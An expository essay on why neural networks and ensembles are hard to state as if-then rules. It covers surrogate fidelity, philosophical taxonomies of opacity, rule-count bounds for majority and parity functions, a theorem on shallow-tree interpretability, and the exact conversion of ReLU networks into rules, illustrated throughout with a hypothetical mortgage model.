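# Opaque and transparent models in machine learning: why neural networks and ensembles are hard to state as if-then rules

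## What makes a learned model transparent or opaque

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to examples instead of writing its instructions by hand. A bank, for instance, gives a learning algorithm the records of past borrowers, and the algorithm produces a model, which is a function that takes a new applicant's details and returns a decision or a score. Some models are transparent, meaning that people can read them in the form the computer stores. A small decision tree, for example, is a handful of questions with outcomes attached, and anyone can follow it from top to bottom. A model is opaque when a person cannot follow its decision logic even with access to all of its numbers and code. Neural networks are the usual example.

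The difference matters most to people who must account for what a model does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank that uses a learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank answers that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been dropping. In a test of ten applicants whom a separate panel of human judges rated equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

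How much an auditor can learn about why an algorithm is judging people by race depends on the kind of model. If it is a complicated neural network, or the product of a genetic algorithm (a search method that repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions), Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it "may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" the algorithm is doing this. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities), the auditor may discover that the model uses address as a proxy for race, marking down people who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas.

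The case is invented, and it combines two claims. It is hard to dispute that people can read some models and not others. The claim that a model's type determines whether people can read it is shakier, and knowing what each type does with an application form helps explain why.

### How four kinds of model reach an output

Suppose the bank's decision tree first tests whether income is above 30,000. If it isn't, the output is a refusal. If it is, the tree tests whether the applicant has ever lived in one of twelve listed postal districts. The tree has three end points, or leaves, and each path from the root to a leaf is one if-then rule, a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, give this output". The whole model comes to this:

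- If income is 30,000 or less, refuse.
- If income is above 30,000 and the applicant has lived in a listed district, refuse.
- If income is above 30,000 and the applicant has not lived in a listed district, approve.

An auditor still has to look up who lives in those districts, but knows where to look.

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In the perceptron, an early and simple version, that function returns one if the sum is over a threshold and zero otherwise. A single perceptron is therefore a readable rule, such as "approve if twice the income minus three times the debt exceeds some value." The rule becomes hard to read when the outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. As Stein and Raidl (2026) describe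 in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, training starts from some initial set of weights, measures how far the network's predictions are from the true answers in the data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

A network with twenty inputs, two layers of a hundred neurons each and one output neuron has 12,301 weights and constants, which is tiny by current standards. No single one of them states a rule about postal districts. The district input feeds all hundred neurons in the first layer, each of which combines it with the other nineteen inputs, and the neurons in the second layer then combine those results.

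A random forest is an ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many smaller models. The learning algorithm grows several hundred decision trees, each from a different random sample of the records and with a random choice of inputs available at each question. Every tree classifies a new applicant, and the forest returns the majority verdict. (Boosted ensembles add up scores from their trees instead of counting votes.) A patient person can read any one of the trees, but a majority refusal from a forest of 500 rests on at least 251 separate paths, and another applicant's refusal may rest on a different set.

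The fourth kind of model is a program produced by genetic programming, the variant of the genetic algorithm that evolves whole programs instead of having a person write them. Creel explains the process in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. It begins with a large pool of program fragments, assembles them into programs and runs these on the task. The programs that do best then swap parts at random, the fragments mutate at random, and the process repeats. The final program runs one instruction after another, like any other software, but it is hard to read because it contains so much useless code. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says that evolved programs are often very long, with many irrelevant components around the working core, and that extracting this core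 by hand is sometimes almost impossible. An evolved credit program might add an applicant's debt to a total and subtract it again forty instructions later, since the selection process rewards good results and need not penalize useless code. A genetic algorithm is a search method, though, and it can also find something short, so its place on the list of opaque methods is open to dispute.

### Rules that imitate a model

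Even if a model is not made of rules, one can build a set of rules that behaves like it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, defines such a surrogate in the standard way, as a simpler model, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, trained to approximate the original model, or "teacher," while remaining readable. According to the survey, methods for fitting the best possible tree to data apply directly to surrogates, with the teacher's outputs in place of the true answers.

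That substitution means a surrogate has two scores, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which a surrogate gives the same answer as the model it imitates, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a network decides 900 of 1,000 past cases correctly, and a small tree agrees with it on 950 of them. The tree's fidelity is 95 percent, but its accuracy could be anywhere from 85 percent, if the network was right in all 50 cases where they disagree, to 95 percent, if the tree was right in all 50.

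*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, gives an example. A surrogate tree only three questions deep agreed with a boosted ensemble on 92.1 percent of cases held back from training. Deeper trees would agree more often, but their rules would be longer. *ReasonX* also compares the surrogate with a tree of the same maximum depth that serves as a model in its own right. Both trees use capital gains, but the surrogate uses education where the other tree uses age. Someone who read the other tree to learn what the ensemble was doing would therefore have picked out the wrong variable.

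High fidelity does not make a surrogate a good predictor either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict numbers and found surrogates that matched the network closely but missed the gains that made it better than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogates predicted worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. This matters little to the bank's auditor, since the lawsuit is about what the model does, not who will repay. The auditor has more reason to worry about the few percent of cases where the surrogate and the model disagree. If the address effect changes the result for only one applicant in thirty, a surrogate with 95 percent fidelity can omit it entirely.

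### Secrecy, ignorance and what is left

A refused applicant usually cannot see the model at all, and that kind of darkness needs a different remedy. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates opacity as deliberate corporate or state secrecy from opacity as technical illiteracy, and both of these from an opacity that comes from the learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, draws the line according to who is in the dark. Under what he calls shallow opacity the customer does not know why the bank's system said no, but the bank could find out if it wanted to. Under standard opacity the bank's own analysts do not know. (He adds a "deep" variety, where even the best efforts of experts could not remove it.)

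European law also distinguishes between a model that is secret and one that is hard to understand. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data were used in the decision and how. A firm that claims trade secrets must give the material to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The court also held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, which implies that a person can be given the algorithm and still not understand the decision.

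Researchers can now test something close to the mortgage story on language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) whose weights anyone may download. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) gave several such models loan applicants who were identical except for race. On average, minority applicants were less likely to be approved or got worse terms. Cook and Kazinnik then measured how strongly each layer's internal activity reflected race and added a signal to counteract it, which cut the average gap in loan terms between white and Black applicants by about a third. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied a small model that admitted 26 percent more white than Black applicants in an invented admissions task. They located "race subspaces", directions in the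 network's internal activity that carry information about race, and reduced the bias by 37 to 57 percent by averaging out the differences along them. However, changing the format of the prompt could change how the network represented race.

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. Their main model, Google's Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters, approved 27.13 percent of the Black-named applications and 27.27 percent of the white-named ones, so it was fair judged by its outputs. But the average difference in its internal activity between paired applications grew from nearly nothing in the first layer to a large value in the next-to-last. When the researchers amplified that difference and added it to the middle layers, the model refused almost all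 of the 32 white-named applicants it had previously approved. They then looked for the responsible part with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into thousands of separate features, but found no feature that stood for race. They suggest that either the network spreads the information over many features or their autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

"Nearly impossible to understand" is too strong for networks today. Experts who have a network's weights can sometimes show that it holds information about race and that this information can affect its decisions. But these researchers had an easier job than the bank's auditor, because they knew what to look for and race was in the input, as a name or a plain label. A direction in a space of thousands of numbers is also very different from a rule about postal districts.

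### What an expert with full access still lacks

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that produces the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for instance whether one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution.

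The three-rule mortgage tree easily passes the first two tests. The network with 12,301 parameters needs 12,100 multiplications for each decision, which would take a person about 34 hours at one every ten seconds. Decomposability is fragile even in simple models. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader could wrongly conclude from a positive weight that vaccines cause flu.

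Creel, a philosopher of science, objects to using stepping through as the test of transparency. After those 34 hours, the person would know how one applicant was refused but almost nothing about the rest. No one would call a program transparent if the only path a human could trace led straight to an error message. She replaces the test with three kinds of knowledge. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, with particular hardware and data.

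In practice, a model can have one kind of transparency without another. With a small neural network, one can follow every neuron's response, and so in a sense know how the code works, but still lack functional transparency because one doesn't know why the network classifies as it does or how much each neuron contributed. An evolved program also lacks functional transparency when its owner knows roughly what class of algorithm it belongs to but not the algorithm itself. Run transparency can expose problems that reading the code would not. Creel mentions balloon-borne telescopes whose data cosmic rays corrupt by flipping bits, and scores for the risk of reoffending that count past arrests in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime depends on race. Similarly, even a perfect statement of the rules in the bank's model would not reveal that prejudiced loan officers had made the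 decisions in the training records.

Of Creel's three kinds of transparency, a set of if-then rules provides the functional kind. Commentators have blamed neural networks' lack of it on many different properties. Anders Søgaard, whose work Stein and Raidl discuss alongside their own, tries to determine which of these properties actually cause opacity. He first distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, upon inspection, why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data. He then tests five properties by adding each to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree, and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

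Most of the suspects go free:

- **Continuous values.** A tree that asks whether you are taller than some height and older than fifteen works on continuous quantities, and anyone can follow it.
- **Nonlinearity.** A tree that puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other, computes a nonlinear function in four short rules.
- **Parameters without a direct meaning.** The inner neurons of a network stand for mixtures of inputs, but so does mass, which is volume times density, and a tree with a question about mass is no harder to read.

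A decision tree with thousands or millions of nested questions is too large for anyone to follow, so size alone is enough for inference-opacity. It is not enough for training-opacity, because each number in even a huge tree still reflects a simple statistic of the whole data set. Training-opacity comes from incremental learning, in which the algorithm updates the weights batch by batch, so the result depends on the order of the examples. Even a network with two parameters has this problem unless training is guaranteed to reach the same result in any order.

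Stein and Raidl go further on the opacity of training. They treat training as a complex dynamical system, full of feedback and sensitive to its initial weights and data, and conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since removing those properties would change how networks learn. The auditor doesn't need to understand training to state a trained network's rules. Two networks with identical weights treat every applicant alike, so one set of rules describes both, even if one got its weights from a million loan records and the other got them by luck.

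Søgaard's test relies on intuition at the decisive step, because the reader must judge whether the altered model has become opaque. He also grants that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity, and he offers the claim that no small model is inference-opaque as a bold hypothesis. Still, if he is even roughly right, the type of model matters much less than Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example suggests.

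### Opacity and the type of model

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine also challenge the importance of model type. They argue that opacity depends on who is asking and for what purpose. They reject a "received view" among computer scientists that opacity is an intrinsic property, which networks have and trees, rule lists and linear models lack. They give two cases against this view. Researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because a network can show how something built a little like a brain might carry out visual tasks. And a molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease will find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, because neither gives the mechanism. Facchini and Termine fault earlier taxonomies, including Burrell's and Creel's, for looking only at the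 inner workings of the system.

Facchini and Termine are right about how people use the word "opaque", but the biologist and the auditor have different complaints. Although the biologist can read the tree, it does not explain the disease. Facchini and Termine call this link opacity and distinguish it from access opacity, the difficulty of understanding how the system itself works. Someone who has to state what a model does faces only access opacity. On access opacity, they concede much of the received view, saying that the inner workings of simple symbolic models are easier to understand and check than those of complex networks. Their point about purpose still applies, though more narrowly, because how exact a statement has to be, and in what vocabulary, depends on its reader.

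That concession depends mostly on the word "simple". Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently readable. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree may be enormous while the path for any single applicant stays short, so each decision is easy to follow even though the model as a whole is not. MIRI's post raises the same doubt as an open question. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it is much less clear whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each.

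A model can be opaque even when equivalent rules exist. According to the survey on combinatorial optimization, any random forest or boosted ensemble is exactly equivalent to a single decision tree. Søgaard cites a similar translation for neural networks. If the inputs take finitely many values, one could even list every possible applicant with the decision for each. But such rules don't help an auditor if they run to billions of lines.

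That suggests a working definition in which a model is more opaque the longer its shortest adequate rule-based description is. A description is adequate if its rules match the model closely enough for the purpose at hand, on the inputs that matter to that purpose. In a discrimination suit, those inputs include the few applicants whom the address rule affects. How to measure the description's length is a separate technical question.

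Under this definition, a large model can be transparent and a small one opaque. A forest of 500 identical copies of the three-rule mortgage tree has 1,500 leaves, but three rules describe it completely. A model that approves an applicant whenever an odd number of twenty yes-or-no answers are "yes" takes only a few lines of code. But changing any one answer flips the decision, so a rule that tests answers individually must specify all twenty, and describing the approvals alone takes 524,288 rules. If rules can include the condition "an odd number of these are yes", one rule is enough.

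## Choosing the form of the rules and how to count them

The length of a model's shortest description in rules depends on which conditions a rule may contain, how the rules combine, which inputs they must cover and what counts as length. These choices can change the length by a factor of several hundred thousand, even though the model stays the same.

### What a condition may be

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is an input, N(x) is the network's output for x, φ is the condition and ψ is the conclusion. The rule holds if every input that satisfies φ gets an output that satisfies ψ.

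The simplest choice for φ is a threshold condition, which compares one input with one value, such as "income above 30,000". On a chart with income and debt as its axes, the boundary of a threshold condition runs parallel to an axis. A weighted-sum condition, the kind a single perceptron tests, compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a value. Its boundary can slant, so researchers call these rules oblique. An M-of-N condition is true when at least M of N listed tests are true, as in "at least three of these five warning signs are present". Wurm's definition also allows "exactly" and "at most".

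Each of these forms includes the previous one. A threshold condition is a weighted sum in which only one weight is nonzero, and a weighted-sum condition is an M-of-N condition with only one test on its list. So if every condition counts as one, moving to a richer form can never make the shortest description longer. It can make each condition harder to understand, though sometimes only slightly. *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (2021), for example, treats the ordinary checklist as an M-of-N rule, with "and" (N of N) and "or" (1 of N) as its extremes. A weighted sum of twenty inputs also counts as one condition, but few people could work out what it means for a particular applicant without a calculator.

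The conditions in a rule can also be concepts that the model has learned. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers. Some of the methods it describes treat each hidden neuron as a concept, write rules for it, and then chain those rules together from input to output. The rule "if neuron 7 is active, refuse" is short, but unless someone can say what neuron 7 stands for, the reader also needs the rules that determine when it is active, and those should be counted too. Fuzzy rules, such as "if income is high and debt is low, approve", are also incomplete until someone defines terms such as "high".

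### Sets, lists and trees

Each rule in an unordered set applies independently of the others, so an auditor can quote one in court by itself. But two rules may assign different outputs to the same applicant, and some applicants may match no rule. Wurm therefore asks whether a set is consistent, meaning that some model could satisfy all of its rules at once, and whether it is exhaustive, meaning that the rules determine the output for every input.

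An ordered list avoids both problems. The reader starts at the top and applies the first rule that matches, and a default at the bottom covers everyone else. But the fifth rule applies only to applicants who matched none of the first four, so the reader can't understand it without reading those four as well.

A decision tree sends every input to exactly one leaf, so it is also consistent and exhaustive. Writing its paths as separate rules makes it longer because the questions near the root are repeated in many rules. *MLIC* (2018), which presents a method for learning classification rules, describes the converted set as the less efficient representation. Converting rules to a tree can be much less efficient still, and *MLIC* gives M-of-N rules as an example that no tree encodes efficiently.

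The number of rules also depends on which output they describe. Suppose four departments of the bank each run four checks, and the bank refuses an applicant who fails all four checks in any one department. Four rules with four conditions each describe the refusals. An applicant is approved by passing at least one check in every department, so describing the approvals takes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 rules, one for each way to choose a check from every department. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) uses a function of this form and shows that no shorter list of conjunctions (conditions joined by "and") is enough. One remedy is the format in *A Multi-Objective Anytime Rule Mining System to Ease Iterative Feedback* (2018), where a set of rules may end with "except" and a second set. "Approve everyone except" followed by the four refusal rules replaces all 256.

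The example is also the worst case for decisions with reasons this short. Cooper and colleagues consider models in which every decision is fixed by some set of at most k input values. They prove that such a model needs at most k^k rules for the approvals and at most k^k for the refusals, no matter how many inputs it has. For k = 3 that is at most 27 rules for each output, so a model has a fairly short description if every decision has a short enough reason.

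### What to count

El Mekkaoui and colleagues list the usual measures for a set of rules as the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. For a tree, one can count the leaves, the internal nodes (the points where the tree tests something) or the depth (the number of tests on the longest path). *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) sets a budget of internal nodes. When every test has two outcomes, a tree with B internal nodes has B + 1 leaves, so either count gives the other. Depth doesn't determine either count, because a tree of depth 10 can have anywhere from 11 to 1,024 leaves.

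Average path length is the average number of tests that an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (Schaaf, Huber and Maucher, 2019) uses it to measure the complexity of trees that imitate networks. The three-rule mortgage tree has two internal nodes, three leaves and a depth of 2, and its rules contain five conditions in total. Applicants who earn 30,000 or less need one test and everyone else needs two. If 40 percent of applicants are in the first group, the average path length is 1.6. If only 10 percent are, the same tree has an average path length of 1.9.

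Average path length thus depends on the population as well as the tree. Schaaf and colleagues say it corresponds to the average length of the rules, but this holds only if each rule is weighted by the number of inputs that use it. The unweighted average rule length for the mortgage tree is 1.67 conditions in every town.

The right count depends on who has to read the rules. A refused applicant follows only one path, so its length is what matters. An auditor looking for a discriminatory rule anywhere in the model has to read every rule, so the total number of conditions is a better measure of the work.

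### A majority vote and a parity check

A model that takes 21 yes-or-no answers and approves an applicant when most are "yes" can be written as one M-of-N rule, "approve if at least 11 of these 21 answers are yes". If each rule may only join single answers with "and", covering the approvals takes 352,716 rules of 11 conditions each, or nearly 3.9 million conditions.

Two steps show why the list cannot be shorter:

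1. Every correct approval rule requires at least 11 "yes" answers. If a rule required only ten, an applicant who gave those ten and answered "no" to everything else would satisfy it, and the model refuses that applicant.
2. Now take an applicant with exactly 11 "yes" answers. A rule that covers this applicant must require 11 of them, so it must name exactly those 11. An applicant with a different set of 11 needs a different rule, and there are 352,716 ways to choose 11 answers out of 21.

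Blais and Tan (2013) credit this bound to Quine in *Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*. They add that majority is the worst case among monotone functions, where changing an input from "no" to "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal.

Using a tree that tests one answer at a time does not help. Cooper and colleagues point out that its depth must be 21, because if the answers along a path alternate between "yes" and "no", the vote is undecided until the last one. The smallest such tree has 705,432 leaves. Half of these are needed for approvals, because each approving path is itself an approval rule, and the other half are needed for refusals by the same argument. A tree that stops as soon as either side has 11 votes has exactly this many leaves. Its average path length is about 18.3 if all patterns of answers are equally likely, but this figure does not show how large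 the tree is.

Parity is even harder to state as rules. Suppose a model approves an applicant when an odd number of ten answers are "yes". An approval rule that left out one answer would cover two applicants who differ only in that answer, and the model approves one and refuses the other. Each rule must therefore fix all ten answers, so it can cover only one pattern. There are 512 patterns with an odd number of "yes" answers, so the model needs 512 rules of ten conditions each. Blais and Tan attribute this result to Lupanov, who also showed that no function of ten yes-or-no inputs needs more than 512 rules.

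Richer conditions also shorten the rule list for parity, but only if the rules can combine them. One of Blais and Tan's lemmas implies that 512 rules are still necessary if each rule consists of a single weighted-sum condition. With two such conditions per rule, five rules are enough. One rule uses "at least three yes and at most three yes" to pick out everyone with exactly three, and the other four do the same for one, five, seven and nine. A named intermediate concept that records whether the answers so far contain an odd number of "yes" answers also shortens the list. Two rules update it at each new answer, so nine updates take 18 rules of two conditions each, with "even" as the default.

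| Permitted form | Majority of 21 answers | Parity of 10 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers joined by "and" | 352,716 rules | 512 rules |
| Tree testing one answer at a time | 705,432 leaves, depth 21 | 1,024 leaves, depth 10 |
| M-of-N conditions, including "exactly" | 1 rule | 5 rules |
| Tree testing weighted sums | 2 leaves, depth 1 | 11 leaves, depth 4 |

The rules in the table cover only approvals, while the leaves include refusals. Even allowing for this difference, the form of the rules affects the count more than anything about the two models does. Readers can learn little about a model's opacity from a report that it "needs 352,716 rules" unless the report also specifies which conditions the rules could use.

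### Covering only most inputs

Rules can also be shorter if they are allowed to be wrong on some inputs or not cover them. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use "completeness" for the share of examples that a set of rules covers. Completeness differs from fidelity because a set of rules can cover every example and still disagree with the model.

For parity of ten answers, Blais and Tan's construction needs only 32 rules of five conditions if the rules may be wrong on a quarter of all patterns. Yang and Tan (2020), in *Approximating Boolean Functions with Disjunctive Normal Form*, work through a simple version. It splits the answers into two groups of five and approves if either group contains an odd number of "yes" answers. Each group takes 16 rules. The rules correctly approve whenever the total number of "yes" answers is odd, because exactly one group then has an odd number. When the total is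 even, they correctly refuse if both groups are even but wrongly approve if both are odd.

The result is 75 percent fidelity with a sixteenth of the rules. But these rules approve half of the applicants the model refuses, which makes them a poor guide for an auditor studying refusals. All of their errors are of this kind. Higher fidelity soon requires long rules again. Blais and Tan prove that with 5 percent error, at least one rule must still test nine of the ten answers.

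Majority needs far fewer rules if some errors are allowed. They report that for any fixed error rate, the necessary number of rules grows roughly like 2 to the power of a multiple of √n, where n is the number of inputs, whereas the exact list grows almost as fast as 2^n. For almost every function of n yes-or-no inputs, though, even an approximate list needs at least on the order of 2^n/n rules.

These results treat all patterns of answers as equally likely, but real applicants give some patterns more often than others. If people who answer "yes" to the first question nearly always answer "yes" to most of the others, "approve if the first answer is yes" may imitate the majority vote very well. This rule would fail on applicants with unusual answers, which is acceptable unless the rules have to account for those applicants.

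### When trees of a fixed depth are enough

So far the examples have been single models. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask in general when a shallow tree can imitate a given model. Let c be a model that answers yes or no, and let H be the class of conditions that a tree may test. Let P be a probability distribution over inputs, such as the population of applicants. The error of a tree T is the probability that it disagrees with the model on an input drawn from P, or one minus its fidelity:

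L_P(T, c) = Pr[T(x) ≠ c(x)]

The theory rests on three definitions:

- The model c is **approximable** by H if, for every distribution P and every error ε above zero, some finite tree has error at most ε. The tree can be as deep as it likes.
- It is **interpretable** by H if there is also a function f such that, for every P, a tree of depth at most f(ε) achieves error ε once ε is small enough. How small may depend on P.
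- It is **uniformly interpretable** by H if one such function works for every P and every ε up to 1.

One might expect many grades of difficulty, with the necessary depth growing slowly for some models and quickly for others as the permitted error shrinks. Bressan and colleagues prove that there are almost none. If H has bounded VC dimension, exactly one of these statements is true:

1. The model is not approximable by H.
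2. The model is approximable but not interpretable, so no function of the error bounds the depth for all populations.
3. The model is uniformly interpretable at constant depth. Some fixed number, which depends only on c and H, is deep enough for every error and every population.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of conditions is, as the largest number of points that the conditions can separate in every possible way. For conditions of the form "income above t", it is 1, because no such condition picks out the poorer of two applicants and leaves out the richer. For straight-line boundaries in a plane, it is 3, because lines can split the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any set of four points in all sixteen. If the VC dimension is unbounded, the theorem's third case gives a weaker guarantee, that the depth grows at most with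 the logarithm of 1/ε. It is an open question whether a constant depth would be enough in this case too.

#### The disc

Bressan and colleagues illustrate all three cases with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disc. The model outputs "yes" inside a circle of radius 1 and "no" outside it. In the first case, the tree can test only the horizontal coordinate, so it cannot distinguish two points one directly above the other, even if one is inside the circle and the other is outside. For some populations its error never falls below a fixed amount, so the disc is not approximable.

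If the tree can test any half-space, which in the plane means one side of any straight line, it can reproduce a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the answer of the closest point in a stored sample. This classifier's regions have straight edges, and with a large enough sample it comes as close to the disc as one likes. But the closer the population lies to the circle, the more finely the straight edges have to follow the curve, so the disc is not interpretable by half-spaces even though it is approximable by them.

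In the third case, no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the circle. A polygon can then run through the ring and separate the two answers perfectly, for every population with no inputs in the ring. If the ring's width is 1 percent of the radius, the polygon needs 23 sides, and at 0.01 percent it needs 223. A tree can test the sides one after another, with a depth of 23 for the wider ring. It can also use lines through the centre to find the right sector and then test only the side there, which reduces the depth to 6 but doubles the number of leaves.

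A smaller example shows how much a single condition can matter. The inputs are the whole numbers from zero up, and the model outputs "yes" for every number except zero. If the tree can only test whether the input is 1, 2 and so on, the model is approximable but not interpretable. When half of the inputs are zero and the rest are spread evenly over a million other numbers, a tree needs half a million tests to bring its error down to 25 percent. If the tree can also test whether the input is zero, one test is enough.

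#### Why there is nothing in between

The proof depends on whether trees can do slightly better than guessing. Suppose that, for some fixed depth d, every population has a tree of that depth with error below one half by some fixed margin. Then, for any finite sample, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives a random mixture of such trees that is right more often than not on every input in the sample. Because the VC dimension is bounded, a fixed number r of trees drawn from the mixture gives the right majority vote on all of those inputs. Replacing each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, each leaf of those copies with a copy of the third, and so on, turns the vote into one tree. This tree has depth at most r × d, and for a suitable sample its error on the whole population is as small as desired.

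If no such depth exists, there is a hard population for every depth, and no proposed bound holds for a weighted mixture of these populations. A model therefore either is not interpretable at all or has trees of constant depth.

Bressan and colleagues extend the result from depth to other measures of size, provided that joining two descriptions with "and" or "or" adds at most one to their combined size, and negating a description adds at most one to its size.

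#### What the theorem leaves out

A constant depth can still be large. If the vote in the proof combines 21 trees of depth 3, the combined tree can have a depth of 63, and a tree that deep can have more than nine quintillion leaves. The third case always applies when the number of yes-or-no inputs is finite, because a tree that tests all of them is exact. The constant is at most 21 for the majority vote, 10 for parity and 2 for the mortgage tree if its two conditions are the inputs. All three models are therefore "uniformly interpretable", though the majority vote needs 705,432 leaves and the mortgage tree needs three.

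The theorem is also stricter than an auditor needs. In the second case, no single depth bound works for all populations, but the bank has only one population, and the auditor can accept a fixed level of error. For any approximable model, some finite tree stays within that error on the bank's population, and it may well be small.

Bressan and colleagues do not address how to find the tree from limited data or with limited computing time. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) continues a line of research on that problem. Koch, Strassle and Tan had proved in 2023 that learning decision trees is NP-hard even for an algorithm that can query the model on inputs of its choice, if it must output a tree. No efficient method can therefore succeed in every case unless P equals NP, and a practical method may return a tree much larger than necessary.

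## Stating a neural network as rules

For the most widely used kind of neuron, a network's weights determine an exact set of if-then rules, and a short program can write them out. An auditor who has the weights therefore doesn't need to fit a small tree to data, which is computationally hard. The difficulty is the number of rules and the form of their conditions.

### One linear rule for each on-off pattern

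A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the unit is off and outputs zero. For any fixed set of on units, only multiplication and addition remain, so the network's output is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus a constant.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units:

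- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- Approve if h1 + h2 > 0.5, and refuse otherwise.

Each unit is on or off, which gives four patterns and four rules:

| h1 | h2 | When this happens | h1 + h2 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | refuse |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | approve if x1 + x2 > 1.5 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 | approve if x1 − x2 > 0.5 |
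| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | 2 × x1 − 1 | approve if x1 > 0.75 |

In the last row, where both units are on, h1 adds x2 and h2 subtracts it, so x2 does not affect the decision.

The table is a complete statement of the network. Written as a tree, it has seven leaves, because three of the four patterns need one more test before the decision. The approvals can be described more briefly, because the sum of two ReLU outputs always equals the largest of four numbers: zero, the first weighted sum, the second, and the two added together. The network therefore approves exactly when x1 + x2 > 1.5, or x1 − x2 > 0.5, or x1 > 0.75, so three rules with one condition each are enough. This shortcut works because the output adds both units with positive weights. The conversion gives an exact set of rules, but not necessarily the shortest one.

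Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that the conversion works for a ReLU network of any depth. For a given pattern of on and off units in the first layer, the off units output zero and the others output weighted sums of the inputs. Each second-layer unit therefore also takes a weighted sum of the original inputs, and the sign of that sum gives the next condition. Repeating this up to the output produces a tree that tests weighted sums and has a linear formula at each leaf. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides and no dents. Networks with smoothly curved units, such as the older sigmoid, can only be converted approximately, by replacing each curve with several straight pieces, which increases the number of patterns.

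### How many patterns there are

A network with n hidden units has at most 2^n on-off patterns, but many of these may be impossible. If one unit is on when income is above 30,000 and another is on when income is above 50,000, any applicant who turns on the second also turns on the first.

In a one-layer network with two inputs, each unit corresponds to a straight line across the plane and is on for inputs on one side of it. The first line splits the plane in two. The second adds at most two regions, the third at most three, and so on, because the earlier lines cut each new line into at most that many pieces. Ten units therefore produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + ... + 10) = 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 1,024 conceivable on-off patterns can occur.

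More inputs allow more regions. For one layer of n units on d inputs, the maximum number of regions is the number of ways to choose at most d of the n units. Ten units on ten inputs can produce all 1,024 on/off patterns. The mortgage network with 12,301 weights and constants has 20 inputs and 100 units in its first layer, so that layer alone allows about 7 × 10^20 regions.

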